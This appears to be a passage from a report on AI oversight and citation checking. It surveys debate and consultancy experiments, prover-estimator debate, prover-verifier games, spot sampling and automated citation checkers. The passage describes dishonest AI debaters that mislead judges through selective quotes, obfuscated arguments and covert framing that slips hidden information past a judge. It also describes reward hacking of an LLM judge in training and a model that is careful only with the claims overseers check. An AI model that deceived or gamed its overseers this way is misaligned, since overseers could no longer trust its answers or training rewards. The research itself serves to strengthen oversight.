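Attacking one step works best when the claim depends on every step. Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case even if one fails. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the other side has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

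In their one experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name its digit first |
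|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer accounted for most of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. This helped partly because the judge then compared only two digits instead of ten, although the liar could still choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The same rule matters in the debate about leaks, because if the defender could switch to a third page whenever the challenger found a fault, the challenger might have to refute all twelve. Like genuine quotations, the pixels can mislead through selection, but the experiment involved no language or human judges.

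### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Later experiments came closer to the problem of checking citations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two debaters who had read the story argued for one answer each. Most of the debaters had experience in competitive debate. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The platform highlighted word-for-word quotes from the story, so the judge could trust that they were genuine.

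For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as the debaters and consultants. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked whether it matched. Each debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words. Each model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive.

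| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the first experiment, when GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated passages it had already used. It was also unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer, so judges rejected that answer in most of its dishonest consultancies.

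The errors in human consultancy matter most for AI citations. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That percentage comes from only about 25 errors, but Khan and colleagues also found this to be the most common error in their consultancies. Judges saw more genuine evidence in consultancies than in debates, an average of 5.8 per cent of the story by the end compared with 3.5 per cent. They still made more mistakes in consultancies, because no opponent was there to quote the passage that mattered.

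An AI answer with citations is much like consultancy, since in both a single system decides what the reader sees. The experiment suggests that even exact, verified quotations are a weak safeguard when the same system chooses all of them. It exaggerates the danger, though, because an ordinary assistant doesn't argue for a wrong answer half the time.

When Khan and colleagues selected for persuasive arguments, language-model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancies, it made a consultant with the wrong answer more convincing, and there was no opponent to correct the errors.

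Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. They leave open whether debate would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature. The most common error in their debates was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotations, so an opponent helps only if it can find the right passage.

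*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with language models in every role. Three of the sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. The others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the three sets with articles, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but not having the judge read the article. On the other six, it had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

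An overseer who has time to read the source may do better to read it than to judge a debate about it. Debate is more useful when the source is too long to read, as when an answer cites twelve web pages for one sentence.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how assistants work. The judge was just as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right one. If developers trained a model on these verdicts, they would reward its mistakes as much as its correct answers. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, though it also rejected right answers slightly more often.

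All the models in these experiments are now old, and the results with people are more lasting evidence. The experiments that hid a story or article from the judge tested whether the judge could rely on short passages from it without reading the whole text, but none of the experiments used real AI research reports or links to web pages. The experiments on rewards and training described below used only code, logic puzzles or mathematics.

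### Using debate to train models

Training a model through debate requires a judge whose verdicts are accurate enough to serve as rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers software can check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

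Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five model pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. The score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters in training because each wrong solution the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat the error.

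Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge verified what the critic said. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was involved, and tended to report the critic's objection as an opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but citations may well have the same problem. A critic may correctly object that a figure covers only one district, but the objection is of little use to a judge who doesn't open the cited page.

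A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This reduces the work the method requires, at least for judging finished answers.

Elasky and colleagues also point out that the earlier gains with hidden stories may have come partly from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking. That gives people who study how models reason a reason to discount the gains, but finding the evidence is much of the help that someone checking a 200-page report needs.

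In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model through debate. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an LLM judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes, so rewards rise while answers get worse.

The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a judge weaker than the model. The model solved each problem and, in a separate role, criticised solutions. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

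| Reward during training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Software compares the answer with the known correct one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between training with the ordinary judge and training with known answers. The gain was only two points, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training went on, while accuracy under the ordinary judge fell. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't lose accuracy if they train for too long.

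The judge still favoured longer text in debate, so in early runs the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. The limit worked, though it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A debate about sources would probably need a similar limit on how much each side may cite, or the critic could cite more evidence than the judge could check.

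### True statements that mislead

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false impression. Suppose the defender proves that leaks wasted 18 per cent less water in 2023 than in 2019, but a hard frost had burst an unusual number of pipes in 2019. The challenger can't win by denying the figure, because it is accurate, even though it is weak evidence that the city has got better at mending its mains.

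*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, describes a version of this problem. A dishonest debater could make a series of true statements that together suggested something false, and the rules forced the opponent to dispute one of them. As a partial remedy, Barnes and Christiano let either side also dispute which answer was better given everything said in the round. In the example, the challenger could accept the 18 per cent and argue that it doesn't answer the user's question.

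The remedy works only if the misleading impression affects the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater can do beyond that question. If several true arguments are good enough to win, the debater can select, frame and order them to serve some other purpose.

They prove this is possible in a mathematical model of debate. One side reports a series of probabilities, and the judge rejects a report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore shift each report slightly in a chosen direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little about a hidden fact unrelated to the debate, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed. A debater that halved its shifts would need four times as many rounds to pass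 on the same amount of information.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose looking for reports that keep erring in the same direction over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. Their model has no documents or human readers, so it can't be used to estimate how often selective framing would mislead people in practice. It does show that a method can guarantee correct verdicts without guaranteeing that everything else the judge learns is accurate.

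### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also fails if the challenger knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They ran debates on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

The debater can do this without knowing where the error is. It picks a statement that would support its answer, sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that statement the same way. After many repetitions, some of the statements will probably be false, but neither side knows which.

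Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, and a quick test can prove that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but always identifying a false one would let an honest debater factor the number, which is far harder than proving that factors exist. The researchers don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that one problem is much harder than the other. In their physics examples, the judge has no such clue.

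The same problem can defeat the halving procedure for the 1,024 zones. Suppose one reading is false, and the challenger knows from a separate audit that the total is wrong but doesn't know which zone's reading is false. At each step it can only guess which half contains the error, and its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the judge instead checks ten zones at random, the chance of finding the false reading is about 1 per cent.

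The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest challenger could say the same of a sound one. In both cases, one side trusts the argument, the other suspects a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This is a good reason to prefer short arguments with exact citations. If a claim rests on two quoted figures, the judge can check both and find any mistake in them.

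### Letting the challenger estimate instead of search

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, argues for a claim. The other, the estimator, judges how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
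2. The estimator gives a probability for each one.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

In the RSA example, the estimator could assign each of the two statements a 50 per cent probability. The dishonest argument needs both to be true, so these estimates are enough to defeat it. This moves the burden of finding something specific from the challenger to the prover. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong in a particular direction, which it can't reliably do because it doesn't know where the factors are either.

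Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it can break its claim into solvable parts in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, and that it needs only computing power comparable to its opponent's.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 steps all being true, and errors in them are independent. If each step has a 99.99 per cent chance of being true, the claim has a chance of about 90 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, that chance falls to about 37 per cent. Few judges could tell 99.9 from 99.99 per cent, so the argument is unstable even if every step is correct.

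If five independent sources each establish the whole claim, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99.97 per cent. Lowering each source's chance to 70 per cent reduces this only to 99.8 per cent. Additional sources can therefore make an argument more stable, provided the answer specifies what each one establishes and the sources are independent, unlike ten reprints of the same press release.

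Without stability, the method still protects against false claims but may reject true ones. An honest prover needs to find only one stable version of its argument, but some true claims may not have one. As in the court's decision in Wonda Day's case, an unclear argument counts against the side that makes it.

The main results also assume that human judgments are correct and that training reaches an equilibrium, which real training may not do. They cover questions for which either answer, yes or no, has a proof that can be checked quickly with the help of those judgments. An early version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, so it remains unclear whether AI systems would learn to estimate well enough and whether ordinary claims with citations usually have stable arguments.

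### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Prover-verifier games train a model to write answers that are easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. In some rounds the prover must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the verifier learns to reject it. In others the prover earns a reward for a correct solution that the verifier accepts. Over time, the prover should learn to write correct solutions in a form that would be hard to fake.

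In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model got 60 per cent of the problems right, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

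Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work. They first train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the finished solution, without changing the answer, so that a weak verifier can check it. Another version of the translator tries to make wrong answers look convincing, so that the verifier learns to catch them.

| Model | Correct answers |
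|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison may overstate the tax, because the model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from a finished solution. The models were small and old, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, though they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

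Developers could apply the same division of work to research reports. One model would write the report, and another would rewrite each claim to include the exact figures and passages that establish it. Anthropic's research system already uses a separate agent to add citations to a finished report. Training such an agent as a translator would be harder for reports than for mathematics, where each problem has a known answer. The verifier would need many examples of claims that someone had already found to be supported or unsupported.

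*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a model's work easier to follow without a verifier. During training, a weaker model takes over at random points in the solution, and the stronger model earns a reward only if the final answer is right, so it has to write in a way the weaker model can continue. In one test, the stronger model at first used a special notation for calculations in 99 per cent of its solutions. It dropped the notation within 20 training updates and remained more accurate than the weaker model. This experiment also used grade-school mathematics, and a model that can continue a solution may not be able to spot its errors.

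### Whether people can judge small steps reliably

Debate assumes that a person can judge at least the last, smallest step. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A short step may still be hard to judge without the rest of the argument, just as a quoted sentence may need the lines around it.

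Zhang and colleagues calculate when a series of small checks is better than one large one. In their method, a person questions a single AI system about its claim, accepts it after enough passed checks, and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose each check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, and the person wrongly fails a sound step 5 per cent of the time.

| Checks required | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
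|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | 95% |
| 5 | at most 3% | 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | 60% |

These figures ignore cases in which the person wrongly passes a bad step. They also assume that the chance of exposing a false claim stays the same however the AI answers. A person can ensure this by picking what to check at random from a fixed list of requirements, but not by checking only the passages that the AI offers. Each extra check leaves the person less time and attention for the others, so splitting an argument into smaller steps helps only if the steps become easy enough to judge to offset the added checks. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with language models in both roles, so they could not measure how often people make mistakes on such steps.

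## Claims that rest on many sources, and checking by other models

A pinpoint citation works only if a single passage establishes the claim, and often none does. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested four fact-checking programs that match claims to short extracts. The programs correctly labelled sentences from AI research reports as "supported" or "unsupported" only 52.5 to 58.5 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers explain that the evidence for such sentences is often spread across a document.

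For some kinds of claim, this difficulty is built in:

- A consensus ("most engineers agree that...") depends on what many people think, and a single paper gives only its authors' view.
- A trend ("leaks have fallen steadily since 2015") needs a figure for every year, because the first and last figures could hide a rise in between.
- A comparison ("the city loses less water than any other") needs a figure for every other city.
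- An absence ("no trial has found that...") needs a search of everything that might contain a counterexample.

One sentence can still support such a claim if someone else has already surveyed the sources, for example in a published review that counts the studies. The reader then relies on the review's count, and the answer should make that clear.

Claims that something is absent, and claims that compare things, are much easier to refute than to confirm. For example, one trial that found an effect disproves the claim that no trial has found one. An opponent in a debate could therefore defeat a false claim of this kind with a single quotation, but no single quotation can confirm a true one.

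### A claim about ten studies

Suppose an AI system writes that, according to research, water utilities lose less water if they lower pipe pressure at night. In this invented example, ten field trials have tested the idea. Six found less leakage, three found no clear change and one found more. The system cites one of the six and quotes it exactly: "Leakage fell by 22 per cent after night-time pressure reduction."

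In under a minute, the overseer finds the sentence, reads the paragraph around it and accepts the claim. The quotation is genuine and the paragraph doesn't qualify it. Reading the whole paper wouldn't reveal the missing evidence, which is in nine other papers. A system arguing the opposite could quote the tenth trial just as accurately.

Linking to all ten papers would make the evidence complete but diffuse. At 8,000 words each, they would take about five and a half hours to read.

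The system could replace the vague claim with one that has checkable parts: "Of the ten trials that met the conditions below, six found less leakage, three found no clear change and one found more." It would quote one passage from each trial. It would also state its rule for choosing trials, such as including only field trials that ran for at least six months, and record which databases it searched, when and with what terms. If the search returned 40 papers, it would give a reason and a short quotation for each of the 30 it left out.

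| What the overseer checks | What the answer supplies | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What each trial found | Ten quoted passages | 7.5 minutes |
| Whether the other papers fail the rule | The rule and 30 quoted passages | 22.5 minutes |
| Whether the search misses anything obvious | Databases, search terms and date | About 5 minutes to repeat it |

The whole check takes about 35 minutes, and an overseer in a hurry could look at only a few of the exclusions. Stating the rule also exposes choices that conveniently support the system's answer. If the system counted only trials since 2012, and the one unfavourable trial dates from 2011, the overseer can ask why it chose that cutoff.

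A search record shows only that certain searches did not find another trial, not that none exists. A claim of absence should therefore be limited to the search and its result, as in "A search of two databases on 3 March returned 40 papers, none of which reported an increase."

Counting trials gives a trial in one street the same weight as a trial across a whole city, and "no clear change" may mean only that a trial was too small to detect a change. Two of the six favourable papers might also describe the same trial. The answer can list each trial's size and location to help the overseer notice such problems. But no passage can settle whether six out of ten justifies a confident statement about what research shows, because that is a matter of judgment.

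### Tracing what a conclusion depends on

Many sentences in a research report have no citation of their own because they build on earlier sentences. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, have a language model identify the earlier sentences that each one depends on. The later sentence then inherits their citations:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ ...

Here C(s) is the set of sources that sentence s itself cites, r₁ and r₂ are earlier sentences it depends on, and V(s) is the full set of sources to check. Suppose a report recommends lowering the pressure at night without citing a source. The recommendation depends on the sentence about the ten trials and on another about costs, which cites one page, so it inherits 11 citations.

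Software can read all 11, but a person who receives them as a single list has diffuse evidence again. It would be better to show the two sentences the recommendation depends on. An overseer who has already checked them then only has to decide whether the recommendation follows. Showing these dependencies also helps overseers decide what to check first, because an error in the count of trials would undermine every conclusion that depends on it.

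This works only if the model first finds the claims. In tests by Han and colleagues, the extraction step found 89 to 92 per cent of them, so about one in ten never reached the checker.

### What spot checks can find

An overseer who can't check every citation can check a random sample. If a share b of the citations is bad, the chance that n checks find at least one bad citation is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the citations are bad, 22 checks have a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one bad one. At 45 seconds per quoted passage, the checks take about 17 minutes. If each citation led to a different 200-page report that the overseer had to read in full, the checks would take nearly 92 hours.

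| Share of citations that are bad | Checks needed for at least a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The top row is realistic for human authors, since *SemanticCite* gives an average citation error rate of 25 per cent for prestigious science journals.

A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If two of the 22 citations are bad, the best estimate is 9 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 per cent. If all 22 are good, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 13 per cent.

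Random checks are also poor at finding one particular error. Suppose a report has 200 citations and its main recommendation depends on a single false one. A random sample of 22 has only an 11 per cent chance of including it. Sampling won't reveal selective evidence either, because every citation will pass if the system cites only the six favourable trials.

A sensible compromise is to check everything that the main conclusions depend on and a random sample of the rest. Huang and colleagues chose claims for their experts by importance and risk. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, suggest prioritizing citations behind central conclusions, numerical findings, choices of method and claims with serious practical consequences. The random sample is still necessary because a model in training could otherwise learn to be careful only with the kinds of claim that overseers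 check.

Fang and colleagues also asked the peer reviewers in their survey how much of the checking AI should do, on a five-level scale from none to all. Reviewers wanted AI to do less of the checking for citations to a method the paper uses, a theory it applies or work it criticises than for background citations. For each of these three types, the odds that a reviewer would choose a higher level were about half the odds for background citations. One reviewer in the interviews wanted to personally check the papers that were critical to a manuscript's overall framing.

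These are preferences, and the survey did not test where AI checkers make mistakes. Background citations can also involve some of the hardest claims to check. The survey's example credits somebody as the first person to work in a field, which is a claim of absence because it means nobody did so earlier.

### Having other models read everything

All these estimates assume that a person does the reading. Another model can read a 200-page report in seconds, so it may seem unnecessary to specify where an answer's support is.

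The low cost of automated checking supports this objection. A checker built by He and colleagues rewrites a claim to isolate what the citation should support, searches the full text of the cited paper, and labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. This costs about $0.011 per citation, or $2.20 for a report with 200 citations. Han and colleagues brought the cost down to $3.46 per thousand claims by checking up to 20 claims about the same source together. This grouping also raised the checker's F1 score from 0.87 to 0.92.

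But cheap checks can be unreliable. The $0.011 version had an average F1 score of 0.60 across the three labels, where 1 is perfect, and the best automatic version scored 0.69. The test had only 144 citations. The models were mostly small ones that newer models now outperform, so better results are probably possible. He and colleagues recommend their system for screening, with experts reviewing what it flags.

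Checkers can do well when an answer says where to look. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on answers that cite a page of a scanned document. The system reads the text and the image of the page, because the support may be in a table or a stamp that text-recognition software garbles. Only the cited page can count as support. The system looks at up to two pages on either side, but only to suggest a correction.

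The system correctly classified about 93 per cent of 928 citations, most of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It also found 97 to 99 per cent of 1,909 errors that AI models had made on their own, and wrongly rejected 5 to 12 per cent of 450 good citations. A version that read only the extracted text wrongly rejected nearly half of the good ones. Splitting each claim into smaller facts lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points, because every extra judgment is another chance for the checker to make a mistake, so splitting may help a person more than it helps software.

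The system also corrects the answers. At the start, only 318 of the 928 citations were correct, a precision of 34.3 per cent. A system could raise this to 100 per cent by deleting every citation except the one most likely to be correct, so Qian and colleagues also report the share of correct claims that the system keeps. Precision rose to between 87 and 90 per cent, and the system kept about 92 per cent of the correct claims. When the text and image of a page clearly conflict, the system keeps the claim and flags it.

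This safeguard doesn't prevent every wrongful removal. For about 31 per cent of the citations to a wrong page, the right page was more than two pages away. In such cases the system removes the claim, even though the document supports it. Qian and colleagues advise keeping a person involved in removals when the stakes are high.

### Choosing how many bad citations to catch

Checkers often disagree about which citations are bad. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 per cent, depending on the checker. When the researchers compared three of the checkers on 300 sentences, another checker accepted 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that one had flagged. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting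 good citations.

The researchers' remedy is to let the user choose what share of bad citations to catch. The checker gives each citation a score, and a guard flags every citation at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the user needs n citations that people have already labelled as unsupported. The guard ranks their scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (target catch rate), rounded up

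With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90 per cent, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new bad citation of the same kind has at least a 90 per cent chance of scoring at or below that threshold. At this setting, the guard flagged about 3 to 6 per cent of the citations from two AI research systems, few enough for a person to review.

The guarantee holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using passages from elsewhere in the right paper, which are usually easy to reject. They then tested it on passages that were on the right topic but did not support the claim. A guard with a 90 per cent target caught only 37 per cent of these, and one with a 98 per cent target caught only 61 per cent. Onweller and colleagues found that such passages are a common fault in AI citations. Resetting the threshold with harder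 examples restores the guarantee, but the guard then also flags more good citations.

### When the checker has all the evidence

The systems from He, Qian and Goo all test whether a cited source supports a claim. None of them would detect the four trials missing from a list of six favourable ones. A checker has to search beyond the answer's own sources to find those.

Huang and colleagues built a checker that searches the web, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. With GPT-4.1, now an old model, it judged 83.4 per cent of claims correctly, for $1.16 each. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3 per cent. At those rates, 200 claims would cost $232 to check individually or $42 in groups of ten. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because experts had used the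 checker's earlier verdicts to help revise the labels it was graded against.

Even $232 is cheap compared with days of expert work, and prices may fall. But a model that has found all the evidence still has to weigh it, and Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, shows how that can go wrong. Xu gave LLM judges 150 claims, each with evidence on both sides, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The correct answer in the dataset was always "conflicting". The judges' instructions included three worked examples and a rule against reducing such cases to one side.

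GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 44 of the 150 claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

Xu then had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra now chose a side on 27 claims, and on 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33 claims and had listed evidence for the other side on 23. In these cases, the judge had typically listed two pieces of evidence against its verdict, so having it read more would not have fixed these errors.

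Common remedies helped only partly. In nearly half of the panel's errors, one of the three models chose neither side, but the other two outvoted it. A confidence threshold could not separate good verdicts from bad ones, because the panel's average confidence was 93 per cent when it was right to choose a side and 90 per cent when it was wrong to.

A checker can sometimes be right to rule against some of the evidence. A careful scientist might also call the mask claim false and mention the exception. The labels come from the dataset, and Xu did not complete an independent check of them. Xu also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the models might do better with more of it. The results are still a good reason to show overseers the checker's list of evidence as well as its verdict. In the example of the ten trials, the list would show the one trial that found more leakage, which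 a verdict of "supported" would hide.

### What people still have to do

Experts who check claims alone can do badly as well. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The experts judged only 60.8 per cent of these tests correctly. Rejecting every one would have scored about 84 per cent, so the experts probably accepted many of the planted errors.

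The experts then audited the work of AI checkers over three rounds, with a stronger checker each time. Wherever the checker's verdict differed from the current label, they compared its evidence with the existing explanation and kept the better one. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent. The three audits together took about half as long as the initial checking. Some of the gain may have come from the experts seeing the same claims again.

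In one round, when the expert was wrong and the checker was right, the expert changed to the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. When the expert was right and the checker was wrong, the checker misled the expert in about one case in six. In 11 per cent of the tests, both were wrong and the error remained. An audit limited to disagreements is likely to miss mistakes that the person and the model share.

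People therefore seem more useful for settling specific disputes than for searching long reports. People also have to label the examples that set a guard's threshold, decide how many missed errors are acceptable, and choose which studies should count. A model can propose answers, but somebody has to be responsible for them. In the example of the trials, a city choosing a cheap experiment might act on six favourable results out of ten, while a city about to rebuild its network might want much stronger evidence.

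Models also do better when the relevant evidence has been located for them. He and colleagues gave the same claims to 18 models with different sets of evidence. Nine were small models trained for the task, and these scored an average of 0.55 with sentences chosen by people, 0.44 with only the paper's abstract, and 0.43 with the results of an ordinary keyword search. The best automatic search matched the sentences chosen by people. For the small models, the choice of evidence had nearly four times the effect of the claim's wording.

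The evidence helped only when it was fairly complete. Finding 50 per cent of the relevant sentences instead of 38 per cent made no clear difference to the verdicts, but the search that found 64 per cent did as well as people. This is another reason to cite a short paragraph instead of an isolated sentence.

Searching the full paper also accounts for about $0.010 of the $0.011 cost of each check. A checker could avoid most of that expense if the answer already identified the right passage. He and colleagues did not test passages chosen by the model that wrote the answer, and a checker that reads only those passages could miss whatever that model left out. A developer could have the checker judge the cited passage every time, then search the full document and other sources for the most important claims and a random sample of the rest.
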